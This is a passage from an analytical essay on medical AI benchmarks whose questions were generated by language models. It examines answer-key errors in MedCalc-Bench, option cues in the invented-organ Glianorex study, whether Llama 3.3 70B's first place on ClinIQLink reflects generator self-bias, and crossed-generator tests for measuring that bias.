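1. DeepSeek-R1 explained the answers to 3,621 multiple-choice exam questions.
2. It turned the facts in its explanations into about ten times as many new questions and answered them. A question about when to use a drug, for instance, could lead to one about when not to use it.
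3. Physicians and advanced trainees marked each answer as acceptable or not, and cleaned up the questions.
4. DeepSeek-R1 answered the questions again, with up to five attempts at each.
5. If all five attempts failed, the question went to a panel of at least two licensed experts.

The last two steps are a weak test of the key, because one match in five attempts is enough to pass. Random guessing among five options would pass 67% of the time. Suppose that a key is wrong and that DeepSeek-R1 gives the same wrong answer with probability r on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five differ from the key, so that the panel sees the question, is

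(1 − r)⁵

If the key was a slip, such as the wrong letter, r might be 0.05, and the panel would see 77% of such questions. If the key reflects an error DeepSeek-R1 has learned, r might be 0.70, and the panel would see 0.2%. Repeated answering can therefore detect slips, badly ambiguous wording and questions that are hard for the model, but it almost never detects a stable error in what the model has learned.

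Reviewers confirmed 34,062 (94%) of 36,213 question-answer pairs as medically correct and useful and excluded the other 2,151. DeepSeek-R1 failed all five attempts on 1,991 of the confirmed pairs. Experts then inspected the explanations for the remaining 32,071, leaving 81% unchanged, editing 16% (more than 5,000) and discarding 3%. Ding and colleagues do not report how many answer keys were changed, which would be the best measure of what human review added.

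The number of explanations equals the number of confirmed pairs minus the 1,991 failures. This suggests that the failed questions were removed from the dataset rather than repaired and put back. If so, DeepSeek-R1 had given the recorded answer to every remaining question at least once, which would favour it in any ranking of models on this dataset. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one generator may have introduced its biases in style and topic.

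Human review is the usual remedy, and ClinIQLink also used it, but the value of review depends on how closely reviewers examine a plausible draft. For *ASCENT* (2026), a set of step-by-step diagnostic problems made from MedQA cases, one reviewer checked 558 cases drafted by DeepSeek-R1, leaving 57.1% unedited and making major changes to 17.5%. Four physicians working from drafts by a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, made major changes to 97.7% of 680 cases. DeepSeek-R1's drafts were very probably better, but different people did the editing, so the gap could also partly reflect how readily each of them accepted a fluent draft.

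### MedCalc-Bench and the limits of exact formulas

Medical calculators should suit symbolic checks well, because a program can apply a published formula without arithmetic mistakes. MedCalc-Bench uses 55 calculators. Each item pairs a patient note from a published case report with a request for a score or measurement, such as creatinine clearance, which indicates how well the kidneys work. GPT-3.5 matched the notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values from each note, and Python scripts computed the answers.

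In this kind of pipeline, errors can enter when the model reads a patient's note. The LACE score, which is not part of the benchmark, is a simple example. It estimates the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. A patient gets 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, a total of 11. If the model overlooks one of the visits, the script adds the points correctly but returns 10 instead of 11.

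*MedCalc-Bench* (2024) distinguishes three main types of error that evaluated models can make: not knowing the formula, extracting the wrong values and calculating incorrectly. The scripts protect the answer key only against calculation errors. A programmer can still enter the wrong formula, and GPT-4 can still misread the note.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test items of the original release in three phases:

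1. **Audit.** Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, examined each answer and how GPT-4 and the scripts had produced it. At least four of the five considered the answer wrong in 279 cases (26.6%).
2. **Recalculation.** Five copies of the same model worked out each score from the note and the question alone, using web search and code. They reached sufficient agreement on 887 items. Their result differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 cases, and in another 66 they found that the note did not allow an answer. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set.
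3. **Physicians.** Three physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed items, one physician per item, without seeing either answer. They agreed with the original answer on 10 items (20%) and with Gemini's on 37 (74%).

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the original answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute. That minimum may be slightly too high, because the physicians sided with the original answer in a fifth of the disputed cases. At that rate, about 229 of the 286 disputed items would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. But the 50 items were not a random sample of the disputed ones, and the 160 items on which Gemini reached no agreement may contain more errors.

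The similar results of the first two phases (26.6% and 27.3%) add little support, since the same model produced both. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that if Gemini consistently misread a scoring rule, a vote among five copies of it would not reveal the error. The physicians' blind answers are much stronger evidence. The original builders had also reviewed the test items by hand, so a human check alone was not enough.

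The errors fall into three groups. In one item, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a haemoglobin value as albumin, giving a physically impossible level that a simple range check would have caught. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice. In others, the calculator did not fit the patient. One question asked for a correction that applies when blood sugar is high, but the patient's was low.

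Some questions have several defensible answers because clinical guidelines differ. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them into equivalent doses of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied high methadone doses by 12, while current guidance multiplies them by 4.7, so 100 mg of methadone a day converts to either 1,200 mg or 470 mg of morphine. A program can apply either rule correctly, but someone has to choose which one to use for the question.

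In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) compared the code for all 55 calculators with clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. One script misspelled "liver disease", so no patient with liver disease received the points for it. In another, two parts of the program used different names for the same field, so no patient received points for chronic illness. Krohn-Grimberghe did the audit alone, with help from language models, and a few of the listed errors are outdated versions of a formula rather than mistakes. However, anyone can confirm the misspelling and the mismatched names in the code.

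Faults in the scripts are unlikely to favour any model, but a model related to GPT-4 might misread a note the same way GPT-4 did and gain a point. The audits do not show how often this happened.

Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items with the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher with the corrected ones. A model that gave all of Gemini's recalculated answers would have scored only about 68% by the original key. Much of the apparent room for improvement on the benchmark came from wrong answers in that key.

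Training on wrong answer keys can also pass the errors to new models. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of the small model Qwen3-8B on the original answers and another on Gemini's. On the 50 items that physicians had answered, the first copy averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary items, because these 50 came from the ones where the two sets of answers differed most. Still, a developer who trains a model on a faulty benchmark may find that it accepts the same faults when used as a checker.

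### Questions about an organ that does not exist

An item can have a correct answer key and still be faulty if the options reveal the answer. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with an invented organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from it (488 in total) and translated them into French. Because the organ is invented and the evaluated models saw the questions but not the textbooks, a test-taker without other clues should score about 25%.

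| Test-taker | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians | 100 English questions with options | 27% each |
| Fourteen models, average | All questions with options | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | All questions with options | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Options only | 46.5% |

The last row isolates the cues in the options. Given only the options, DeepSeek V3 scored nearly halfway between chance and its full score. The options it chose did not differ significantly in length from the others, so length was not the cue. Its written reasoning sometimes favored the most specific option or the one that looked most like a carefully constructed exam answer.

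One of the published questions shows how options can narrow the choice. Each option combines a diagnostic method, a hormone and a treatment. Two options share a method, and each includes a drug that acts on the hormone it names, while the other two have methods and treatments that appear only once. A generator that starts from the right answer and changes one part at a time tends to produce this pattern, so a test-taker can guess that the answer is one of the two similar options. The question also mentions a raised level of the hormone Somnolabilin, and the correct answer is the only one of those two options that names it.

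Griot and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on patterns and test-taking strategies, so multiple-choice tests may overstate their clinical ability. The options-only result supports the first conclusion but leaves more than half of the above-chance score unexplained, and some of that may come from legitimate reasoning. Another question, for example, describes a night-shift worker with a poor diet who drinks and takes little exercise. The keyed answer is a supplement, exercise, less alcohol, a better sleep rhythm and stress management. A sensible reader could choose it over surgery or a transplant without knowing anything about the Glianorex.

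The physicians' low scores count against this explanation, because physicians should have been able to reason in the same way. However, there were only two of them, and they said they mostly guessed. With 100 questions each, a true success rate of a third is still plausible. That rate is far below the models' average, but the physicians' scores are too little evidence to establish that the questions contain no useful clues for human readers.

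Leaked questions are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's 72% score on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English questions, because the evaluated version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released. The results show that the generated questions contain cues, but it is unclear whether human authors would have left fewer. People also write distractors that give the answer away, and the study had no human-written questions about the Glianorex for comparison.

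The physicians who took the test also rated its English questions for quality, giving them 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7, where 7 meant the level of the US licensing exam. Reviewers can therefore approve questions whose options contain strong cues, especially if they mainly judge how well the questions read.

The cues in GPT-4 Turbo's questions did not clearly help it answer them. It scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's, while the fourteen models together averaged 67% and 64%. In French it scored 68% on both. With so few questions, a four-point gap could easily be chance, and Claude did not take the test. Still, the lack of a clear advantage fits the earlier finding that self-bias comes mainly from wrong answer keys. GPT-4 Turbo had learned nothing about the Glianorex in training, so it had no prior errors about the organ to put in the key and repeat in its test answers.

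## ClinIQLink: a benchmark whose generator came first on its own leaderboard

ClinIQLink, a benchmark that the US National Library of Medicine built for a 2025 competition, covers real medicine rather than the invented Glianorex, so its generator may have learned errors about the subject before writing any questions. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote the questions and then ranked first of 25 entries.

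*Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the competition and names Llama as the generator. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) explains the pipeline more fully and estimates how often Llama's drafts were faulty.

### From textbook passage to question

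The questions come from public-domain medical textbooks, with at least two for each subfield of medicine. Many evaluated models have probably seen such freely available books in training, although the questions are private. A program removes boilerplate such as ISBN blocks, discards paragraphs shorter than 15 tokens or two sentences, and applies four filters to the rest.

| Filter | What the program measures | Passage passes if |
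|---|---|---|
| Named-entity density | Share of tokens that a tagging program recognises as part of a name | At least 0.01 |
| Coherence variance | How much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies | At most 0.5 |
| Semantic entropy | How evenly the sentences spread over different topics | At most 0.5 |
| Structural noise | Tables, figure captions and typesetting code | None present |

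The first threshold is easy to meet, since a passage of up to 100 tokens needs only one recognised name. The limit on coherence variance probably rejects almost nothing, because similarities between sentence embeddings mostly fall between 0 and 1, and the variance of numbers in that range can't exceed 0.25. Low variance also doesn't show that a passage stays on one topic, since sentences that are all equally unrelated produce low variance too.

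The entropy filter is stricter. A program groups the sentences by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. With natural logarithms, six sentences split five to one have an entropy of 0.45 and pass, while a three-to-three split gives 0.69 and fails.

For each passage that passes, the pipeline selects a template for one of seven formats, and Llama writes one question with its answer.

| Format | What the evaluated model must do | Scored items |
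|---|---|---|
| True/false | Judge a statement | 813 |
| Multiple choice | Choose the one right option | 765 |
| List | Select every right option | 714 |
| Short answer | Answer in its own words | 427 |
| Short inverse | Explain why a given answer is wrong | 742 |
| Multi-hop | Answer and set out the steps of reasoning | 771 |
| Multi-hop inverse | Find and explain the faulty step in a chain of reasoning | 746 |

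In the two inverse formats, Llama has to generate a mistake and then explain it. A sample item on the ClinIQLink website is about where the sympathetic nerve signals to the face leave the spinal cord. It includes a wrong answer and five steps of reasoning. The answer key marks step 3 as the error, which places the origin too low in the spine. But step 5 repeats the false conclusion, so an evaluated model that chose step 5 would lose most of the marks even though it had also found a false statement.

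Another sample item describes a patient with anaemia and unusually large red blood cells, and asks which deficiency could be contributing. The answer key is vitamin B12. The item's reasoning includes folate deficiency as another common cause, so "folate" would also be correct but would not match the key.

After Llama writes an item, a program checks its structure. If the output is invalid, Llama tries again. The pipeline then removes duplicates and adds stronger distractors to some of the multiple-choice and list questions.

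### How symbolic the checks are

Colelough and colleagues call the pipeline neurosymbolic, with Llama as its "neuro" component. The rules in the 2026 paper cover length, layout, duplicates and the four passage filters, and contain no medical facts. Three of the filters apply a fixed threshold to a measurement that normally comes from a neural network, such as an embedding.

The checks described for ClinIQLink barely meet the definition of neurosymbolic AI in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, because they sort text without reasoning about medicine. They work as format checks, which have the weakest of the four degrees of authority described earlier.

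The pipeline stores the source passage with each item, but people rather than a program compare the two. Colelough and colleagues plan to link future items to a knowledge graph, which would let a program verify the reasoning steps. Until then, the benchmark's medical accuracy depends on the textbooks, Llama and the human reviewers.

### Review by medical students

Llama wrote roughly 20,000 question-answer pairs. Paid medical students read pairs alongside their passages, judged whether each pair was correct, and rated its relevance to general practice from 1 to 5. Students could also leave feedback or file a formal dispute. About 45% of the items went to a second reviewer, and adjudicators settled disagreements.

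By 1 May 2025, the students had verified 5,118 pairs, 2,505 of them twice. The organisers held back another 1,062 pairs with feedback or disputes. They also set aside 140 of the verified pairs because their relevance rating was below 5, which left the 4,978 items on the leaderboard. Most of the 20,000 pairs had not yet been reviewed.

It is hard to tell how reliable the reviews were. Colelough and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for judgements of validity, which would be excellent, but an average of only 0.23 for Fleiss' kappa, a related measure that works for any number of reviewers. The two measures should be close for yes/no judgements by two reviewers, and they do not explain the gap. Reviewers disagreed on fewer than 4.7% of the items they shared, but reviewers who approve nearly everything will rarely disagree.

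The students also judged a finished draft instead of answering the question themselves. This makes a fluent mistake easier to accept, though seeing the passage should help them notice an answer key that contradicts it.

Reviewing each item cost $0.68, a little over half of RealMedQA's $1.21 per rating. At $0.68 each, reviewing all 20,000 pairs once would have cost about $13,600. Running Llama cost at least another $0.28 per item at April 2025 cloud prices.

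Colelough and colleagues conclude that verification costs over ten times as much as generation. This is true only if verification includes the $2.65 per question they spent having people rank the evaluated models' answers, which does not check the question itself. Reviewing a question cost about 2.4 times as much as generating it.

### How often Llama's drafts were faulty

The reviewers' flags can also be used to estimate how often Llama makes mistakes when given the source. Colelough and colleagues report that 1,090 of 5,543 pairs (19.7%, 95% confidence interval 18.6% to 20.7%) contained a hallucination, but their counts support several different rates.

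| Pairs counted as faulty | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,090, as reported | 5,543 | 19.7% |
| 1,102 (641 with feedback and 461 disputes) | 5,543 | 19.9% |
| 1,102, if flagged pairs are extra to the 5,543 | 6,645 | 16.6% |
| 461 disputes only, on the same assumption | 6,645 | 6.9% |

The paper divides by 5,543 for the hallucination rate but by 6,645 for the share of ideal pairs. The earlier overview supports the larger total, because it counts the 1,062 flagged pairs separately from the 5,118 verified ones. If the larger total is right, 16.6% is the better estimate.

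Even this may overstate the number of false answers. A dispute is a report of a factual error, while feedback may be only a comment. The paper also deliberately defines hallucination broadly, including content that is irrelevant or does not follow the instructions. On the other hand, reviewers may have missed some errors.

The rate does not measure how much of Llama's own knowledge entered the benchmark. If a passage recommends a drug for five days and Llama writes "seven days" in the key, Llama may have used a number learned in training instead of the one in the passage, or it may have copied the wrong number from a neighbouring sentence. A reviewer would flag both errors in the same way.

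The difference affects the ranking because Llama is likely to repeat only the learned error when it takes the test without the passage. It is also possible that the textbook is out of date and seven days is current advice, in which case Llama's answer is unfaithful to the passage but medically correct. To separate these cases, someone would have to ask Llama the same questions without the passages and compare its answers with the faulty keys. Neither paper reports doing this.

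Colelough and colleagues also stress that 98.8% of the pairs received the highest "plausibility" rating, and conclude that faulty content usually looks convincing. However, the reviewers were rating relevance to general practice, and a question can be highly relevant to a general practitioner even if its answer is obviously wrong.

### How the scoring works

The score for true/false and multiple-choice questions is the share of correct answers. List questions use F1. In the website's example, the task is to select the four chambers of the heart from six options. A model that picks three of them and one invented chamber has three correct selections, one false selection and one omission, so its F1 is 2 × 3 / (2 × 3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

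Free-text answers are harder to score. A program compares each one with the reference answer at three levels: words, sentences and the whole text. It combines the three similarities as

S_raw = 0.4 C_tok + 0.4 C_sent + 0.2 C_para

and then subtracts 0.25, because even unrelated sentences have a similarity of about that size. Negative results become 0. With similarities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the raw score is 0.60 and the final score is 0.35.

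According to the 2025 overview, a final score of at least 0.95 counts as 1. But the formula as published cannot produce a final score above 0.75, because the raw score cannot exceed 1. Unless the scoring script differs from the published formula, an answer identical to the reference would lose a quarter of the marks.

For multi-hop inverse questions, the program multiplies the similarity by a factor that depends on how far the chosen step is from the one in the answer key. The factor is 1 for the right step, 0.7 for a neighbouring step and 0.3 for a step two places away, and it halves with each further place. The website had announced negative marks for false answers, but the published formulas contain none.

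This method could favour the generator even if every answer key is correct. Llama wrote the reference answers, so an answer in Llama's usual phrasing may resemble them more closely than an equally good answer in different words. The method is also a poor test of medical accuracy. As Colelough and colleagues acknowledge, embedding similarity does not capture whether one statement logically follows from another, so an answer that reverses the meaning of the reference can still score well.

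They found the automatic measures ineffective at separating the best free-text answers from mediocre ones. But the overall score is a plain average of the seven formats, so four sevenths of it comes from those measures.

### Where Llama's lead comes from

Forty-three teams registered for the competition, but only one, Preceptor AI, submitted working systems. The other 22 entries are public models that the organisers ran. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and they include none of the leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o or Claude. The table shows the top three.

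| Format | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Large | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.775 |
| True/false | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| List | 0.682 | 0.645 | 0.658 |
| Short answer | 0.235 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| Short inverse | 0.488 | 0.472 | 0.493 |
| Multi-hop | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.311 |
| Multi-hop inverse | 0.450 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| Overall | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.528 |

Llama leads Mistral Large by 1.1 points out of 100 overall, almost entirely because of list and multi-hop inverse questions. The two models are level on multiple choice, true/false and multi-hop questions, and Mistral leads by 2.5 points on short answers. Mistral's average over the five formats other than list and multi-hop inverse is slightly higher, at 53.3 against Llama's 53.1.

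Some of these gaps could be chance. For Llama's multiple-choice score, the standard error is

√(0.796 × 0.204 / 765) ≈ 0.015

so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. If two models had answered separate sets of questions of this size, the margin on the difference between them would be about 4 points. It is smaller here because they answered the same questions, but calculating it requires the results for each item.

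On the list and multi-hop inverse questions, the margin of error on the difference in scores would be about 5 points if every answer scored either 0 or 1, and partial credit reduces it. Llama's 5.2-point lead on multi-hop inverse is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Its 3.7-point lead on lists is less certain but may well be real.

Llama's lead over Mistral Large on the multi-hop inverse format owes a lot to a weak result for Mistral, which came only eighth. Llama might have an advantage in detecting these errors, because it placed each faulty step and wrote the explanation of what was wrong with it. But Phi-4, a much smaller Microsoft model with no known link to Llama, scored within a point of it, and the even smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct also beat Mistral. Llama 4 Scout, a newer member of the generator's family, scored 0.388, lower than Mistral.

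A low rank on ClinIQLink doesn't necessarily reflect weaker medical knowledge, because scores, including those on list questions, depend partly on whether a model follows the required output format. On lists, Qwen3-32B scored only 0.373, compared with 0.737 on multiple choice, whereas a Preceptor AI system that also used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.583. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the most extreme case, with zero on both multiple choice and true/false. It surrounded its answers with so much reasoning that the scoring script found no valid answer to any of the 813 true/false questions.

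The top true/false scores may also reflect faults in the questions. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout all scored 0.822. Colelough and colleagues interpret the similar scores as a common ceiling for current models. If the three models missed mostly the same statements, some of the answer keys could be wrong, as with the PubMedQA and MedMCQA questions that twelve models all missed. The leaderboard does not show which statements each model missed.

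### The human ranking

Because the automatic measures worked poorly, the organisers also asked reviewers to rank free-text answers. For each question, the reviewers saw eight answers in random order: six from public models (including Llama 3.3 70B), one from Preceptor AI, and the benchmark's own reference answer. They ranked the answers from best to worst and labelled each one good, okay or bad. The overview's abstract calls the reviewers a physician panel, but its main text describes them as paid medical students.

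In the 2026 paper, the eighth set of answers appears as an internal model called ClinIQLink. These are almost certainly the reference answers, which would mean that Llama wrote two of the eight answers to each question, one with access to the textbook passage and one without.

All eight ranked near the middle, with no statistically significant differences between them. If the ClinIQLink "model" is the reference answers, the reviewers did not clearly prefer those answers, even though students had already checked them against the textbook.

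One reason may be that reviewers rarely agreed on the order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.06 and 0.18 across the four free-text formats. These values are close to zero, although Colelough and colleagues describe the agreement as good. Reviewers agreed more on the three quality labels, with kappas from 0.57 to 0.61. The study therefore can't confirm Llama's first place or show that the leaderboard was wrong.

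The 2026 paper also reports that hallucinations fell from 27.1% for a model with one billion parameters to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. None of the eight sets of answers came from a one-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how this comparison was made. The 70-billion-parameter model is presumably Llama 3.3. If so, its reported hallucination rate was half as high when answering without the passages as when writing questions with them, probably because the two rates measure different things. Writing an item involves producing a question, a key and often distractors or a deliberate mistake, so more can go wrong.

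### Self-bias or a strong model

A self-bias smaller than those in earlier experiments could account for Llama's whole lead. In the Silencer experiments, the average self-bias for language understanding was 0.058, which corresponds to about 3 points for models that score around 0.53. Just over a third of that would be enough to put Llama ahead of Mistral Large.

Human review should have reduced the bias on ClinIQLink, however. If Llama's chance of repeating a wrong key were 0.40 higher than another model's, as in the earlier example, its bonus would be 6.8 points with 17% of the keys in the test wrong, and 1.2 points if review reduced that share to 3%. Nobody knows the true share among the 4,978 items, and many flagged items may have had other faults, so these numbers only indicate how much difference review can make.

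The reviewers were also well placed to catch the errors that help Llama most. When Llama relies on its own knowledge instead of a passage that conflicts with it, the answer key contradicts text that the reviewer can see. An outdated statement in the textbook is harder to notice, but it gives Llama no special advantage.

This protection probably misses some faulty distractors. Suppose a passage names three side effects of a drug and Llama adds a fourth as a false option. If the drug does cause it, a reviewer checking the passage would have no reason to object. Llama would probably reject the option again when tested and get full marks, while a model that correctly selected it would lose some. List questions contain several distractors, so this could explain part of Llama's lead on them. But multiple-choice questions can have the same flaw, and Llama has no lead over Mistral on those.

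The free-text scores show little sign that Llama benefited from being compared with its own wording. Llama ranked third on short answers, fourth on short inverse and joint second on multi-hop, although it wrote the reference answers for all three. This is only weak evidence against a bias, because the similarity score separates models poorly and Llama might have ranked even lower on references written by another model.

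Results from other benchmarks are mixed. Llama 3.3 70B also came first on HealthBranches, which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, 2.6 points ahead of Phi-4. Its lead over Phi-4 on ClinIQLink's multiple-choice questions is 2.1 points, so the lead is no larger on the questions Llama generated. However, the HealthBranches audit could only raise Llama's score, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Two other comparisons point the other way. *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, from Sophont, gives Llama 3.3 70B a win rate of 0.322 on open-ended medical tasks, below the much smaller Qwen3 8B at 0.398. On ClinIQLink's four free-text formats, Llama is ahead, averaging 0.372 to Qwen's 0.353. But Sophont ran Qwen3 8B in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and this could explain why it ranks higher on Medmarks.

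The other comparison involves Llama 4 Scout, which scored 50.9% on an exam-based medical benchmark from the evaluation company Vals AI, well below Mixtral-8x22B at 62.1%. On ClinIQLink's multiple-choice questions, Scout scored 77.6% and Mixtral 75.2%. This reversal is consistent with a benefit to the generator's model family. However, the larger Llama 4 Maverick scored only 43.3% on the Vals AI benchmark, so a problem with the Llama 4 models' output or settings may have lowered both models' scores there.

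The simplest explanation for Llama's first place is that it was one of the strongest models in a field without the best closed ones. Self-bias is not needed to explain the results, but they cannot rule out a bias of a point or two, which is as large as the gaps between the top three. The results support the conclusion that Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Phi-4 performed about equally well on this test, but not that Llama had the most medical knowledge.

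Colelough and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing the overlap "for transparency" in the overview's description of the evaluated models. They did not test whether the overlap affected the ranking, and the limitations in their 2026 paper do not mention it. *VeriSim* (2026), which describes simulated patients for testing medical AI, raises a similar problem in its own method, where one base model both generates the patients' statements and checks them. The check reduced the hallucination rate to 6.7%, but the paper warns that this rate could reflect a model agreeing with itself.

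## Testing for a generator's advantage and reducing it

Llama 3.3 70B may have come first on ClinIQLink because of its skill, because it wrote the questions, or both. To separate these explanations, another model could write a second version of the benchmark, with new questions from the same textbook passages, and every model would take both versions. If Llama's lead shrank on the version it didn't write, authorship would be the likely reason.

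### The crossed-generator test

Suppose model A writes version V_A of a benchmark and model B writes version V_B. Let S(A, V_B) be A's score on the version that B wrote, and so on. The test compares the gap between the two models on each version:

D = [S(A, V_A) − S(B, V_A)] − [S(A, V_B) − S(B, V_B)]

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. If A is simply the better model, it leads by the same amount on both versions, so its lead cancels out. If one version is harder, it lowers both models' scores equally, so the difficulty cancels out too. The result is the sum of the two models' home advantages, the extra points each gets on its own version.

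Two unrelated models, or anchors, show how much of D belongs to each generator. The scores here are invented.

| Evaluated model | Version by A | Version by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 70 |
| B | 72 | 71 |
| Anchor 1 | 70 | 66 |
| Anchor 2 | 64 | 60 |

A scores 6 points higher than B on A's version and 1 point lower on B's, so D is 7. The anchors average 67 on A's version and 63 on B's. A is 11 points above that average on its own version and 7 above it on B's, a home advantage of 4 points. B is 8 points above the average on its own version and 5 above it on A's, a home advantage of 3. B has this advantage even though it scored 1 point lower on its own version than on A's, because its own version was 4 points harder for the anchors.

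The test can miss an advantage that the two generators share. Suppose 10% of the keys in each version are wrong, and both generators repeat a wrong key 60% of the time, whichever of them wrote it, while the anchors do so 30% of the time. Each generator then gains 3 points over the anchors on both versions, and D is zero. This could easily happen, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Only a comparison with a human-made version would reveal the shared advantage.

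The test also needs many questions. If all four scores are around 70% and their errors are independent, the 95% margin on D with n questions per version is

1.96 × 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

This margin is about 6.5 points with 765 questions, the number of multiple-choice items in ClinIQLink, and about 2.5 points with 5,000. The true margins would be somewhat smaller because the models answer the same questions. At ClinIQLink's rates for generation and review, a second version with 5,000 items would cost roughly $4,800. That many items would be enough to detect a combined home advantage of 3 points, but not one as small as Llama's 1.1-point lead.

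### Patient records written twice

Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, ran a crossed test on a medical benchmark. It contains the records of 1,268 fictional patients with 5,602 visits between them, built from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The generator was Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Kimi reads 7,003 exam questions and lists the diagnoses and findings in each. It labels every finding as key, supporting, background or distractor.
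2. A program matches the names to standard medical vocabularies. Kimi then classifies how strongly each finding points to each diagnosis, and the results form a knowledge graph.
3. A program combines questions into one patient if they share a diagnosis and fit the same sex and a similar age.
4. Kimi writes the patient's background and a timeline, and adapts the notes so that they read as one history.
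5. A program computes the answers to most of the tasks from the graph.

The models have to list a patient's diagnoses, summarise the record, find the sections that support the diagnoses, and work out the clinical question behind a vague request for a scan. Scores run from 0 to 1. Among ten models, Kimi came first on diagnoses with 0.732, ahead of OpenAI's GPT 5.3 with 0.703. Kimi had the second-best average rank across the tasks, behind GPT 5.3.

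To test whether Kimi benefited from its own writing, Park and colleagues had GPT 5.3 rewrite the narratives and backgrounds of 100 patients. The diagnoses, findings, laboratory values, order of events and answer keys stayed the same. Kimi, GPT 5.3 and two anchors (Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5) then worked from both sets of records. The table shows how each score changed when GPT's text replaced Kimi's. The last row applies the formula for D to these changes.

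| Evaluated model | Diagnoses | Summary | Retrieval | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | +0.025 | −0.004 | −0.074 | −0.032 |
| GPT 5.3 | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.144 | −0.012 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.003 | +0.003 | −0.087 | −0.020 |
| GLM 5 | −0.021 | +0.027 | −0.058 | −0.041 |
| D | −0.035 | +0.001 | −0.070 | +0.020 |

D averages −0.021. It would be positive if models did better on their own text, because Kimi would have done relatively worse and GPT 5.3 relatively better. On retrieval, GPT 5.3's score fell by 0.144 on its own text, about twice as much as the anchors' scores did. Kimi's score fell almost exactly as much as the anchors' on retrieval and imaging, and it rose on diagnoses.

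These results give no sign of a generator's advantage, but they are imprecise. Each score comes from only 48 to 135 items, and the only statistically significant change was Claude's fall on retrieval. Park and colleagues treat changes of up to 0.05 as negligible, but Kimi's lead over GPT 5.3 on diagnoses was only 0.029. On three tasks, one neighbouring pair of the four models swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.80), which roughly fits their description of the leaderboard as essentially unchanged. The description does not fit retrieval, where the correlation was −0.40.

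It is unclear why every model did worse at retrieval with GPT's text. The program grades each section of a record by the findings that the original exam question placed there. If GPT 5.3 moved a finding to another section or left it out, the grades would no longer match the text. The question would again have changed after the check, and this would affect all models.

The experiment tests only whether Kimi benefits from its own wording, and Kimi had limited freedom in choosing that wording. When Kimi adapted the account of a patient's current illness, it had to keep every clinical detail and could add only one or two opening sentences. Much of the text therefore came from the exam questions and had little of Kimi's style for any model to benefit from.

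The swap did not change Kimi's influence on the answer keys. The answer key for a summary is a list of up to 20 findings that Kimi labelled as key, and the retrieval grades combine those labels with how Kimi related findings to diagnoses. If Kimi tends to label unusual findings as key, it could gain points from this with either version of the text. The diagnosis task, on which Kimi came first, is less exposed to this problem because the diagnoses follow from the exam questions' own answers.

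A physician checked part of the graph and judged 119 links between diagnoses necessary. The graph contained 111 of them, including 15 that physicians had added by hand. This check did not cover Kimi's choice of key findings. When seven physicians tried the tasks on 13 patients, they averaged 0.664 on diagnoses, close to the better models, but only 0.051 on summaries, where the ten models scored between 0.385 and 0.550. The physicians may have written much shorter summaries. Even so, the summary key seems to give higher scores to a way of summarising that models share and physicians don't, and replacing one model with another can't detect that kind of advantage.

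### When a strong model looks like a favoured one

In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tried a similar swap outside medicine, on a benchmark about turning scientific papers into policy briefs. In one task, the evaluated model decides whether a paper supports or contradicts a claim. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original claims, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a second set. The researchers tested a related model from each company rather than the generators themselves.

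| Evaluated model | Claims by o3 | Claims by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.61 | 86.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.97 | 89.00 |

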